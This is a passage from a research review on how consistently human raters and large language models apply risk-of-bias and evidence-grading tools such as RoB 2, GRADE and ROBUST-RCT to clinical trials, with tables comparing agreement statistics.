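Randomly paired raters also agreed on joint ratings, which were no more reliable. However, Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, describe the same study as finding higher agreement among working group members after consensus. Both accounts could be true if they use different baselines. A joint rating by two people may be more reliable than one person's rating but no more reliable than the average of two independent ratings, in which case discussion helped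 no more than averaging would have.

None of these doubts seems large enough to explain the whole difference. But the study covered only 16 outcomes. It also tested only GRADE, so it is weak evidence about tools such as RoB 2, which have more questions and require the rater to find the answers in a trial report.

### RoB 2 in ordinary use

The results for RoB 2 are much less encouraging. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters independently applied the tool to the primary outcomes of 70 randomly sampled trials. Their agreement on the overall verdict, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24).

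Raters agreed most on the randomization process (kappa 0.45), where the guidance describes concrete things to look for. They agreed least on deviations from the intended interventions, where kappa was 0.04 when they assessed the effect of assignment to a treatment and 0.21 when they assessed the effect of adhering to it. The other domains ranged from 0.22 for missing outcome data to 0.30 for selection of the reported result.

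The raters had substantial expertise in systematic reviews, so inexperience does little to explain their difficulties. Minozzi and colleagues attribute these to poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter, new terminology, the wording of the signalling questions, and domains that work differently from those in RoB 1. Wang and colleagues likewise complained about the tool's complexity.

Raters can agree often and still have a kappa of 0.04 if they called nearly every trial "low" in that domain. Fleiss' kappa is also usually unweighted, so it treats small and large disagreements alike. Even so, the overall figure is poor for a tool meant to tell trials apart.

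Part of the trouble may come from the rule that the overall verdict follows the worst domain. Suppose a trial has no real flaws, but each of two reviewers has a 10% chance of finding a spurious concern in any given domain. They will agree about any one domain 82% of the time. But each reviewer has only a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong in all five, so they will agree on whether the trial is clean just 52% of the time. Every extra domain is another chance for one of them to raise a concern that the other doesn't. The same rule can also hide disagreement, because two reviewers who spot the same glaring flaw will both rate the result "high", however much they differ about everything else.

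Applying the tool took an average of 28 minutes per outcome, which may help explain how people misuse it. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) examined 208 reviews whose authors said they had used RoB 2. Twelve had used the domains of RoB 1 instead. Another 59 did not state how many primary outcomes they had, which left 137 that could be checked against the guidance.

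Of these 137 reviews, 95 (69.3%) passed, but the test was lenient. A review passed if it contained at least as many RoB 2 assessments as primary outcomes, so all 78 reviews with a single primary outcome passed automatically. Of the 59 with several primary outcomes, only 17 (28.8%) passed. The other 42 had one verdict per trial instead of one for each result.

The reviews in this sample included 17 trials on average and, where they stated the number, about two primary outcomes. At 28 minutes per assessment, one reviewer would need about 16 hours to assess both outcomes in every trial. Giving a single verdict per trial halves that time, but it probably harms reliability as well as validity. If nobody specifies which result the verdict covers, one reviewer may be thinking of deaths and the other of pain scores, and they can disagree without either making a mistake.

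Human raters have agreed more with each other using ROBUST-RCT so far, but the sample is very small. *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (interval 0.30 to 0.60) between human reviewers before they discussed their ratings. The published version, *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, covers nine drug trials, each rated on the six core items.

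ROBUST-RCT has no overall verdict, so the nearest comparison for its 0.49 is the range for the RoB 2 domains, 0.04 to 0.45, rather than the 0.16 for RoB 2's overall verdict. The two studies also used different trials and raters.

Pooling the items may inflate the figure further. The study's main analysis, which compares language models with the reviewers' consensus, combines all six items, and the human kappa may combine them too. If two reviewers rated every trial "low" on sequence generation and "high" on blinding, kappa would be undefined for either item alone, because every trial would have the same rating. Pooled across both items, kappa would be 1, even though the reviewers had not distinguished between any of the trials. Real ratings are less extreme, but any consistent difference between items raises the pooled kappa. The figure is a reason to run a larger comparison of the two tools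 on the same trials.

### Grading the same body of evidence

Studies of GRADE in working reviews have found lower agreement than the direct test did. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their own reviews, on bronchiolitis in children, torn rotator cuffs, and pain after hip fracture. Two reviewers independently graded each body of evidence, making between 24 and 51 assessments per review. All the reviewers had at least four years' experience of systematic reviews.

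The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has its own guidance, which resembles GRADE but gives teams more freedom in how they combine the domains. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, tested it on 22 reviewers, most of them from the centres that produce the agency's reviews. Each reviewer completed ten exercises on antidepressants and arthritis drugs, then reconciled their answers with a partner. Berkman and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, so the figures in the last two columns below are not directly comparable with the kappas beside them.

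| | Bronchiolitis, Hartling and colleagues | Rotator cuff | Hip fracture | Randomized trials, Berkman and colleagues (AC1) | The same, after pairs reconciled (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreement | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Directness | 41% agreement | 100% agreement | 100% agreement | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
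| Overall grade (all exercises) | 0.44 | 58% agreement | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

(The percentages are raw agreement, which Hartling and colleagues used wherever a reviewer gave every item the same rating and kappa could not be calculated.)

In Hartling's study, reviewers agreed most on consistency in every review where kappa allows a comparison. For this domain they had a rough numerical guide based on I², which estimates how much of the variation between study results is beyond chance. They generally called results inconsistent when I² was above 50% and consistent when it was below 20%. They disagreed more when nobody had pooled the studies, because then they had no I² to consult.

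Precision was a problem in every review, partly because some fields have no accepted threshold for a benefit that matters to patients. The reviewers concluded that they needed to set a threshold for each outcome in advance, which is not a standard step in a review. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest grade, "very low". Some thought it should be kept for cases with no evidence, and that any evidence, even one study, deserved at least "low". Reviewers who disagree about this can give a study different grades even when they agree about all its flaws.

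In the AHRQ study, reviewers agreed fairly well about several of the domains, at least for randomized trials, but diverged when they combined them into an overall grade. Discussion within pairs raised agreement (AC1) on precision from 0.23 to 0.47 and on consistency from 0.51 to 0.70, but on the overall grade only from 0.20 to 0.24. Since the guidance let reviewers use GRADE's algorithm, their own numerical weighting or a qualitative judgment, two pairs could accept the same facts and weigh them differently.

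Berkman and colleagues gave the reviewers a quality rating of good, fair or poor for each study, so the agreement of 0.67 in the risk of bias domain for randomized trials partly reflects their having seen the same ratings. For non-randomized studies, where the reviewers didn't know the criteria behind the ratings, agreement was 0.11.

More experienced reviewers tended to agree more often about the domains and less often about the overall grade, though few of these differences were statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it may be because experienced reviewers have developed their own ways of weighing evidence. The wider literature is mixed on the effect of experience on agreement. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023) reports that earlier studies found fair to substantial agreement on overall GRADE ratings, depending on factors such as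 the raters' experience.

Mustafa's raters agreed much more, but some of the gap disappears once their figure is converted to about 0.5 for a single rater, which is close to the 0.44 for the bronchiolitis review. The material probably accounts for more of the gap. Mustafa and colleagues studied quantitative syntheses, where raters can read a pooled estimate and its interval. In *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, a journal article on the AHRQ exercises, Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013) report that agreement suffered when the evidence was not suited to pooling and reviewers had to rely on their own judgment. Only one of the ten exercises included a pooled result from randomized trials, and agreement on that one was substantial.

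Neither study collected overall impressions from its reviewers. Those impressions might have agreed even less on evidence this untidy, so low agreement among reviewers using the tool does not count against structured appraisal. It does show that experienced people can follow a structured procedure on the same evidence and often reach different conclusions.

### Where the agreement comes from

A structured tool can make reviewers more consistent with each other by having them consider the same things. When two reviewers are asked for an overall impression, one may think about dropouts and the other about the size of the trials. With a tool, both reviewers assess dropouts and trial size. The tool can also give them shared thresholds for terms such as "large" or "inconsistent".

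The checklist by Meader and colleagues breaks GRADE into narrow questions about a pooled analysis. Seven reviewers, six of them without formal GRADE training, applied it to 29 analyses, with two reviewers on each. Agreement was good on 70% of the items. Weighted kappa was 0.89 for whether the trials used random sequences and 0.98 for whether the people assessing outcomes were blinded.

Agreement was also almost perfect on every question about imprecision, where Hartling's reviewers had struggled to agree. One reason is that the checklist's questions cover sample size and whether the estimate is consistent with both benefit and harm, but do not explicitly include a threshold for a difference that matters to patients. Meader and colleagues attribute the high agreement to how little judgment these items need. Reviewers who want to know whether a drug's benefit is worth having must still make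 the judgment that caused Hartling's reviewers to disagree.

Narrow wording does not always produce agreement. The checklist users agreed less often than chance would predict on whether the patients and treatments in the trials were applicable to the question. The item on missing data had a fixed cut-off, asking whether the analysis included more than 80% of the participants, but its kappa was only 0.44, with a wide interval. The reviewers worked mainly from published reviews, not the original trial reports, so they may sometimes have had to guess the percentage.

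A rule for combining the answers can hide such disagreements. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) describes a statistical model that uses checklist answers to calculate how likely each GRADE rating is. When two researchers used this system independently, their overall ratings agreed with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.79 (0.65 to 0.93). They agreed perfectly on risk of bias, even though they had answered several of the underlying questions differently.

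The ratings for indirectness show how this happens. The two researchers agreed very little about whether the patients and treatments were applicable, yet kappa for the domain was 0.69. The model gives most weight to whether a trial measured a substitute for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, and the researchers agreed on that. Their other answers hardly affected the result. By contrast, people in the AHRQ exercises agreed on much of the input but combined it in different ways.

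Llewellyn and colleagues also had a reviewer with no GRADE experience use the system on 15 reviews, while a long-standing member of the GRADE working group rated the same reviews in the ordinary way. This time the weighted kappa was 0.11. The researchers thought the model penalized variation between studies too heavily, so they adjusted it. They also made it penalize unclear reporting, as GRADE's guidance allows. Kappa rose to 0.35, but they had tuned and tested the model on the same 15 reviews, so it might be lower on new ones. With so few reviews, the estimate is also very imprecise (the interval in the paper's table is −0.09 to 0.87).

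Seven of the 15 overall ratings still differed after the adjustment, and the system gave the lower rating in nearly all of those cases. The expert tended to disregard a flaw too small to lower the rating by a whole level, as GRADE's method of subtracting levels encourages. The model instead lowered the rating when small flaws in several domains added up. Two people who both used the model would have agreed about those reviews, because the model would have determined how small flaws were treated for both of them.

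## How well do language models match human reviewers when they fill in these tools?

In most tests, language models have agreed with published human ratings on RoB 2's overall verdict only slightly more than chance would predict. Agreement has been higher with some simpler tools, and in one study a newer model did clearly better than two older ones on the same trials. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to 2025, partly because publication is slow. One study published in September 2026 ran its model in the winter of 2024–25.

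Researchers began automating these assessments before chatbots existed. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes RobotReviewer (2016), a classifier trained on labelled trials that judges several RoB 1 domains and identifies supporting text. The first tests of chatbots gave conflicting results, according to *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025). Pitre and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Cochrane authors on 157 trials and found a kappa of 0.16 for the overall RoB 2 verdict. Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024) reported kappas of 0.54 to 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.76 to 0.96 for Claude, depending on the domain. Average accuracies were 84.5% and 89.5%, according to the magazine Applied Clinical Trials. But Lai, Ge and colleagues used a modified RoB 1, counted only two possible verdicts,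 and took their 30 trials from three reviews.

### Four models and 200 trials

Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, registered their plan before collecting data. Between March and May 2025 they tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and xAI's Grok 3, all released within the previous six months. They used reviewers' published ratings as the reference standard. One hundred trials came from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1, and another hundred came from meta-analyses that used RoB 2 and appeared in leading medical journals. The models received the full article and, where available, the trial's protocol. A second investigator repeated every assessment from a new account to see whether each model would give the same ratings again.

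| | o3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoB 1: kappa with published ratings | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| RoB 1: kappa between the model's two runs | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| RoB 2: kappa with published ratings | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| RoB 2: kappa between the model's two runs | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| RoB 2: share of high-risk trials rated "high" | 55% | 5% | 50% | 20% |
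| RoB 2: share of trials with any concern that the model flagged | 96% | 47% | 98% | 94% |

For RoB 2, the 95% intervals for all four kappas measuring the models' agreement with published ratings include zero. Agreement was better with RoB 1, but the tool may not be the reason, because the trials and the human reviewers also differed. The RoB 1 kappas also cover judgments on seven separate domains, while the RoB 2 kappas cover only the overall verdict, which a single concern in any domain can change.

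All four models flagged too much, giving significantly more "some concerns" and "high" ratings than the human reviewers had. Three of them caught nearly every trial with a published concern, but only because they raised concerns about most trials. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardly ever rated a trial "high" and missed more than half of the trials with concerns.

Nyrhi and colleagues point out that trained people often reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, so the models may not look much worse than a human colleague. But the models agreed with themselves much more than they agreed with people, which suggests that random error is not the main problem. If a model and the reviewers were tracking the same quality and differed only through random error, test theory predicts roughly:

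expected agreement ≈ √(model's agreement with itself × agreement between human raters)

With Minozzi and colleagues' figure of 0.16 for human raters, the formula gives an expected kappa of √(0.48 × 0.16) ≈ 0.28 for o3. The observed kappa was 0.06, and the upper end of its interval was only 0.18. Grok 3 also falls short of its expected figure of about 0.29, while the intervals for the other two models are wide enough to include theirs. The formula strictly applies to correlations, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that o3 fairly consistently applied a different standard from the reviewers.

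### Other models on the same tool

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, on 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews. They wrote a separate prompt for each domain, including the official instructions but leaving out the name "RoB 2" so that the model would be less likely to repeat published ratings from its training data. They ran every prompt three times and kept the most common answer. The model's overall verdict matched Cochrane's on 41 of the 100 trials, with a weighted kappa of 0.22. Claude 3 Opus, released just after the main test, did no better, with a kappa of 0.19.

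Claude 2 tended to underestimate the risk of bias, whereas the 2025 models tended to overestimate it. In 18 domain judgments, Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors gave opposite ratings, one "low" and the other "high", and Claude 2 gave the "low" rating in 16 of them. When the investigators rechecked the trial reports, they agreed with the Cochrane authors in six cases and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12, they would have chosen "some concerns", so they disagreed with the published rating too.

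Most of these studies have only one set of human ratings. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) added a second. Three reviewers who had not seen the published ratings assessed 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis, and settled their differences by discussion. o3 gave the same overall verdict as this panel on 46% of trials (linearly weighted kappa 0.23) and the same as the original review authors on 36% (0.14). The panel and the review authors agreed on 54% (0.36). On this evidence, o3 was worse than a second team of human reviewers, but the gap was smaller than it would be against an ideal reviewer, and the intervals overlap.

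o3 rated 17 of the 50 trials "high", compared with 11 for the panel and six for the review authors. The panel agreed with only five of o3's 17.

Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, reported one of the best results for RoB 2, a weighted kappa of 0.51 for GPT-4o on 84 trials. In 2026, Nagao and Kawakita compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on 180 trials from obstetrics and gynaecology reviews. GPT-5 matched the published overall verdict on 60% to 62% of trials in its three runs, compared with 45% and 43% for the two older models. This is the best evidence here that newer models are improving at the task, because all three were given the same trials and prompt.

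| Study | Model (year of release) | Trials | Same overall verdict as published | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 (2023) | 100 | 41% | 0.22, weighted |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 100 | 45% | 0.19, weighted |
| Taneri | GPT-4o (2024) | 84 | 59% | 0.51, weighted |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 (2024–25) | 100 | – | 0.06 to 0.13, unweighted |
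| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 (2025) | 50 | 36% | 0.14, linear weights |
| Nagao and Kawakita | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 180 | 43% | – |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-4o (2024) | 180 | 45% | – |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5 (2025) | 180 | 60–62% | 0.36 to 0.40 |

### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the scatter in these results comes from the use of different statistics. Taneri's weighted kappa was 0.51, but the unweighted kappa, calculated from the full table of verdicts in the paper, is 0.33. The weighted figure is higher because it gives partial credit for one-step disagreements, and GPT-4o never confused "low" with "high". The same calculation on the trial-by-trial ratings that Gandhi and colleagues published gives an unweighted kappa of 0.07 between o3 and the review authors, nearly the same as the 0.06 that Nyrhi and colleagues found for o3 on other trials.

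The mix of trials also affects agreement. Cochrane authors had rated only five of Taneri's 84 trials "low", whereas review authors in the study by Gandhi and colleagues had rated more than half of theirs "low". Being too strict lowers a model's agreement only a little on trials that people also judged harshly. Sixty of Taneri's trials also came from a single review, on exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, so the result depends heavily on how one team applied the tool. GPT-4o's results vary between studies, with reported kappas from 0.24 to 0.51. A 2026 overview, *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, cites kappas of 0.24 on 100 trials from high-impact journals and 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns, both from Kuitunen and colleagues.

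Accuracy can overstate how well a model matches human reviewers when most of the reviewers' ratings are the same. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 29 trials and counted "some concerns" and "high" as one category. The model's domain judgments matched the Cochrane authors' judgments 73.1% of the time on the first run and 75.9% on the second. But the Cochrane authors had rated 114 of the 145 domains "low", so rating every domain "low" would have scored 78.6%. Unlike that approach, the model did find some of the flawed trials, but its agreement beyond chance was only fair, with a kappa of 0.32 for the first run and 0.34 for the second when the published counts are pooled.

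Prompts affect how much a model may infer when a report leaves out a detail. RoB 2 lets reviewers infer a "probably yes", as with the pharmacist's envelopes in the painkiller example. Gandhi and colleagues prompted o3 to rely strictly on reported information and not to extrapolate. That instruction discourages invented facts but also the inferences that RoB 2 allows, which may explain part of o3's severity. The papers by Gandhi, by Nyrhi, by Taneri, and by Lai, Lin and Liu all adapted prompts or prompt frameworks from the 2024 study by Lai, Ge and colleagues, so their results are less independent than those of four unrelated papers would be.

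Changing the prompt had only a modest effect on Claude 2's agreement with human reviewers on the same trials. The kappa for the overall verdict was 0.22 with the main prompt, 0.28 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 0.19 with minimal instructions, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The minimal prompt produced the highest raw agreement (47%), though Eisele-Metzger and colleagues warn that it may be more exposed to published ratings in the training data. If models reproduce such ratings, any of these studies could overstate how well models would do on new trials.

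Missing protocols caused many disagreements about selective reporting, because a reviewer needs the original plan to tell whether the trial investigators changed it. All four models in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. When the researchers substituted the published domain rating in cases where a model had cited the missing protocol as its reason for concern, kappa for that domain rose to about 0.95 for o3 and DeepSeek V3. Part of this increase is automatic, since the procedure replaces the model's answers with the reference answers. Agreement on the overall verdict barely improved, with a kappa of 0.05 for o3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V3. Better access to protocols would therefore improve agreement on selective reporting but do little for agreement on the overall verdict.

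Human reviewers also disagree about the reference ratings, an objection Sahu (2026) raises to the Claude 2 study in a letter, *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*. This disagreement limits how well even a perfect model could score. By the formula above, a rater who always gave the average verdict of a large group of reviewers could expect a kappa of about √0.16 = 0.4 with any one of them. Published ratings usually reflect more than one person's opinion, so the limit is probably somewhat higher. Most of the models scored well below 0.4, so unreliable reference ratings only partly explain their low scores.

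Review teams also develop conventions that outsiders don't know. In a later study by Minozzi's group, cited by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, agreement among four raters on the overall verdict rose from a kappa of −0.15 to 0.42 after they wrote a document on how to apply RoB 2 to their topic. A model that works from the general guidance is in the same position as those raters before they wrote the document. Giving the model a team's own document would be a fairer test and would take little extra work.

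### Which domains models handle well

| RoB 2 domain | GPT-4o and published ratings: weighted kappa, Taneri | o3 and the panel: weighted kappa, Gandhi and colleagues | Review authors and the same panel: weighted kappa | GPT-5 and published ratings: agreement, Nagao and Kawakita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization process | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 69% |
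| Missing outcome data | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 80% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 47–51% (range for all three models) |

Models and people both do best on randomization, probably in part because trial reports describe it in standard phrases. Both are weak on deviations from the intended interventions, where o3's agreement with the panel was no better than chance. On the last three domains, o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the review authors did, but with 50 trials the intervals are too wide to establish that it was better.

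The pattern has exceptions. Randomization was the worst domain for o3-mini-high, at 62% accuracy, and Claude 2's highest kappa was 0.31, for missing data. The disagreements about randomization often concerned allocation concealment, which Claude 2 tended to treat as adequate when the Cochrane authors objected that the report did not establish it.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, found the opposite problem with prompts written by an optimizer called GEPA. In GEPA, one model answers labelled practice examples, a second reviews the results and rewrites the instructions, and the program keeps the versions that do best. They supplied 30 examples for each of RoB 1's seven domains, then tested the resulting prompts on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses.

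With OpenAI's small 2025 models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, kappa was 0.60 for random sequence generation, 0.39 for blinding of participants, 0.30 for allocation concealment, 0.19 for blinding of outcome assessors, 0.11 for incomplete data, and about zero for selective reporting and "other bias". Two open-weight models, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-oss-20b, showed the same pattern with mostly lower figures. Kappa for incomplete data was low partly because the pipeline converted each paper to plain text, which loses the flow diagrams where many trials report their dropouts.

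The optimized prompts made the models' ratings cautious. When a report stated only that staff had used "pre-labelled envelopes", the human reviewers rated concealment "low" risk, while the model rated it "unclear" because the text did not specify whether the envelopes were sealed, numbered or opaque. Li and colleagues thought the model was right, although its rating would still be recorded as an error in a count of disagreements.

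Li and colleagues also compared their optimized prompts with three handwritten ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The optimized prompts had a median accuracy of 0.59 across the domains, against 0.49, 0.42 and 0.38 for the handwritten ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to two of the handwritten prompts, which ask for answers such as "probably yes", because Li and colleagues converted every "probably" into "unclear". The RoB 2 algorithm, for example, treats "probably yes" as "yes". The optimized prompts did worse than the handwritten ones on incomplete data (0.39, against 0.55 to 0.68). Their accuracy on selective reporting was 0.78, but reviewers had rated 89% of the trials "low" in that domain, so rating every trial "low" would have been more accurate.

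### Simpler tools and other kinds of study

In May 2025, *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* tested four models with ROBUST-RCT on nine drug trials. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by AC2, was 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.65 for Qwen3-235B, 0.60 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are much higher than most of the RoB 2 kappas, but AC2 is a more lenient measure. The answers have four levels, and ratings one step apart earn about 83% of the credit for an exact match. On the RoB 2 trials in the Nyrhi study, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an AC2 of 0.45 but a kappa of 0.13. The ROBUST-RCT result is promising, but it rests on 54 judgments and cannot show that the tool itself makes models more reliable.

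*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on the 11 signalling questions of QUADAS-2 for ten diagnostic studies. An answer counted as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. The models scored between 67% and 74%, with Grok 3 the highest. About 3% of the answers reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning.

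Some errors came from faulty reasoning. One model read that the person who performed the first test did not know the result of the second, and concluded that the person who performed the second did not know the result of the first. In other cases a model accepted a diagnostic method as accurate because the authors had called it "standardized", or because a rater who used it twice got consistent results. Treating consistent results as evidence of accuracy confuses reliability with validity, a mistake people also make.

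For non-randomized studies, Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT with ROBINS-I in 2026. They made the test easy in two ways. They included only studies on which two human teams had given the same domain ratings, and they scored a model only where its own two runs agreed. Even so, Gemini matched the human overall verdict in 40% of studies and GPT in 23%. Claude was the most instructive case. Its two runs agreed on 80% to 98% of judgments, depending on the domain, but its agreement with people ranged from 14% to 69%. Anyone who had checked only whether Claude repeated itself would have thought it an excellent reviewer. (The AC1 figures in the abstract must be weighted in some way, because several are higher than the raw agreement, and a plain chance correction can't produce that.)

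### Finding the facts or judging them

A model's answer can differ from a reviewer's because the model missed a sentence or interpreted it differently. Better document search would fix only the first problem. Lai, Lin and Liu sorted the 74 disagreements in their study by comparing the model's reasons with the Cochrane authors'. In 19 cases, the model and the authors had extracted different facts. In the other 55, about three quarters, they had extracted the same facts but drawn different conclusions.

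In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The models didn't have to search the papers, because they received the passages that human reviewers had already selected. They then rated each domain of the Navigation Guide, a tool for environmental research. Their ratings matched the human consensus exactly in 51% to 65% of cases, while people matched each other in 88% to 91%. Most of the gap disappears if "low" and "probably low" count as the same answer, with the models at 92% and 96% and the people at 98% to 99%. As in most of the RoB 2 tests, the models tended to give the more severe rating.

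Huang and colleagues provide the most recent evidence, with ten models that include two from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Baichuan M3. They used 1,048 RoB 1 judgments for which human reviewers had recorded the supporting sentences, and asked each model for a verdict and its evidence. Even when the model's quotation overlapped with the reviewers' by at least 80%, its verdict often differed from theirs:

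| Model | Different verdict despite nearly the same evidence |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% |
| GPT 5.1 | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% |
| Baichuan M2 | 40% |

Huang and colleagues call these cases reasoning failures. Some surely are, but the envelope example shows that a model's judgment can differ from the published verdict and be better argued. It is safer to conclude that models now find much of the evidence reviewers rely on, and that most of the remaining disagreement is about what that evidence implies.

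### A model beside a human rater

None of these results supports leaving the assessment to a model alone, and almost all of the investigators say so. Several suggest a supporting role instead. Nyrhi and colleagues propose that the model could sort the trials, so that people fully assess the ones it flags and only spot-check those it rates "low". Alternatively, it could replace one of the two human assessors, with people resolving the disagreements. The ROBUST-RCT study suggests using the model to break ties between two people.

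The 50 trials that Gandhi and colleagues reported individually allow a rough check of all three against the panel's consensus.

o3 would have saved little work as a sorting tool, because it rated only 12 of the 50 trials "low" and people would still have had to assess the other 38 in full. Of those 12, the panel rated seven "low", three "some concerns" and two "high", and a spot check might have missed the two "high" trials.

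o3 looks more useful as a second assessor. It gave the same overall verdict as the original review authors on 18 trials, and the panel agreed with 13 of those verdicts (72%). On the 32 trials where o3 and the authors differed, the panel agreed with the authors less than half the time. A matching verdict from o3 was therefore some evidence that the panel would agree with the human verdict, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. Nearly two thirds of the trials would have needed a third opinion.

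o3 would have made a poor tie-breaker on the trials where the panel and the review authors disagreed. Its verdict matched the panel's on ten of them and the authors' on five, and differed from both on about a third.

Some review teams already use newer models in this way, but they differ in whether people rate the studies before seeing the models' output. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, a 2026 review, versions of Claude up to Opus 4.6 made a first assessment with RoB 2, and two authors rated the studies independently before they saw it. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* collected assessments from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Microsoft Copilot, had Claude Opus 4.5 reconcile them, and gave the consolidated version to people for review. The first approach produces independent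 human and model ratings that can be compared. In the second, the human reviewers start from the consolidated assessment, and if they accept it, nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same one on their own.

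## Should the model or a fixed rule combine the answers?

Where a tool has a fixed rule, the evidence favours having the model answer the narrow questions and a program compute the verdict. Language models often give verdicts that don't follow from their own answers, and these verdicts usually match human ratings less well than computed ones. But the advantage is small for the strongest models, and a strict rule can turn a few wrong answers into many wrong verdicts.

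### The same answers, combined in two ways

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials from Cochrane reviews. Half the trials came from reviews of the effect of assignment to a treatment and half from reviews of the effect of adhering to it. They prompted the model to find the relevant passages, answer RoB 2's signalling questions and then judge each domain. Three experienced reviewers rated the same trials and reached a consensus. The model assessed each trial twice, taking about two minutes each time, while the reviewers averaged half an hour.

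The model's answers to the signalling questions matched the reviewers' answers 83.2% of the time on average (95% interval 77.5% to 88.9%). The researchers then ran the model's answers through RoB 2's official algorithm and compared the resulting verdicts with the model's own.

| Verdict | Claude's own verdict: agreement with reviewers | Verdict computed from Claude's answers: agreement with reviewers |
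|---|---|---|
| Randomization process | 85% | 85% |
| Deviations (effect of assignment) | 65% | 67.5% |
| Deviations (effect of adhering) | 55% | 95% |
| Missing outcome data | 84% | 84% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 76% | 85% |
| Selection of the reported result | 94% | 94% |
| Overall (assignment trials) | 65% | 65% |
| Overall (adherence trials) | 70% | 90% |

(The paper labels some columns inconsistently. One table swaps the figures for the reviewers and the Cochrane authors in the row for the overall verdict on assignment trials. The figures above follow the paper's other tables.)

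Both large gains come from the 20 adherence trials, which are a poor test. The reviewers had rated 19 of them "high" for deviations and all 20 "high" overall, mainly because trial reports seldom give enough information about adherence. Answering "high" every time, without reading the trials, would therefore have scored 95% and 100%, and the computed verdicts did no better. Claude's own verdicts scored lower because it tended to choose "some concerns", even when the algorithm derived "high" from its answers. The algorithm corrected that tendency, but these trials can't show whether it would help distinguish good adherence trials from bad ones.

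In the assignment trials, which had more varied ratings, the computed overall verdict and the model's own each matched the reviewers 65% of the time. Always answering "some concerns" would have matched them 75% of the time, because the reviewers gave that rating to 15 of the 20 trials.

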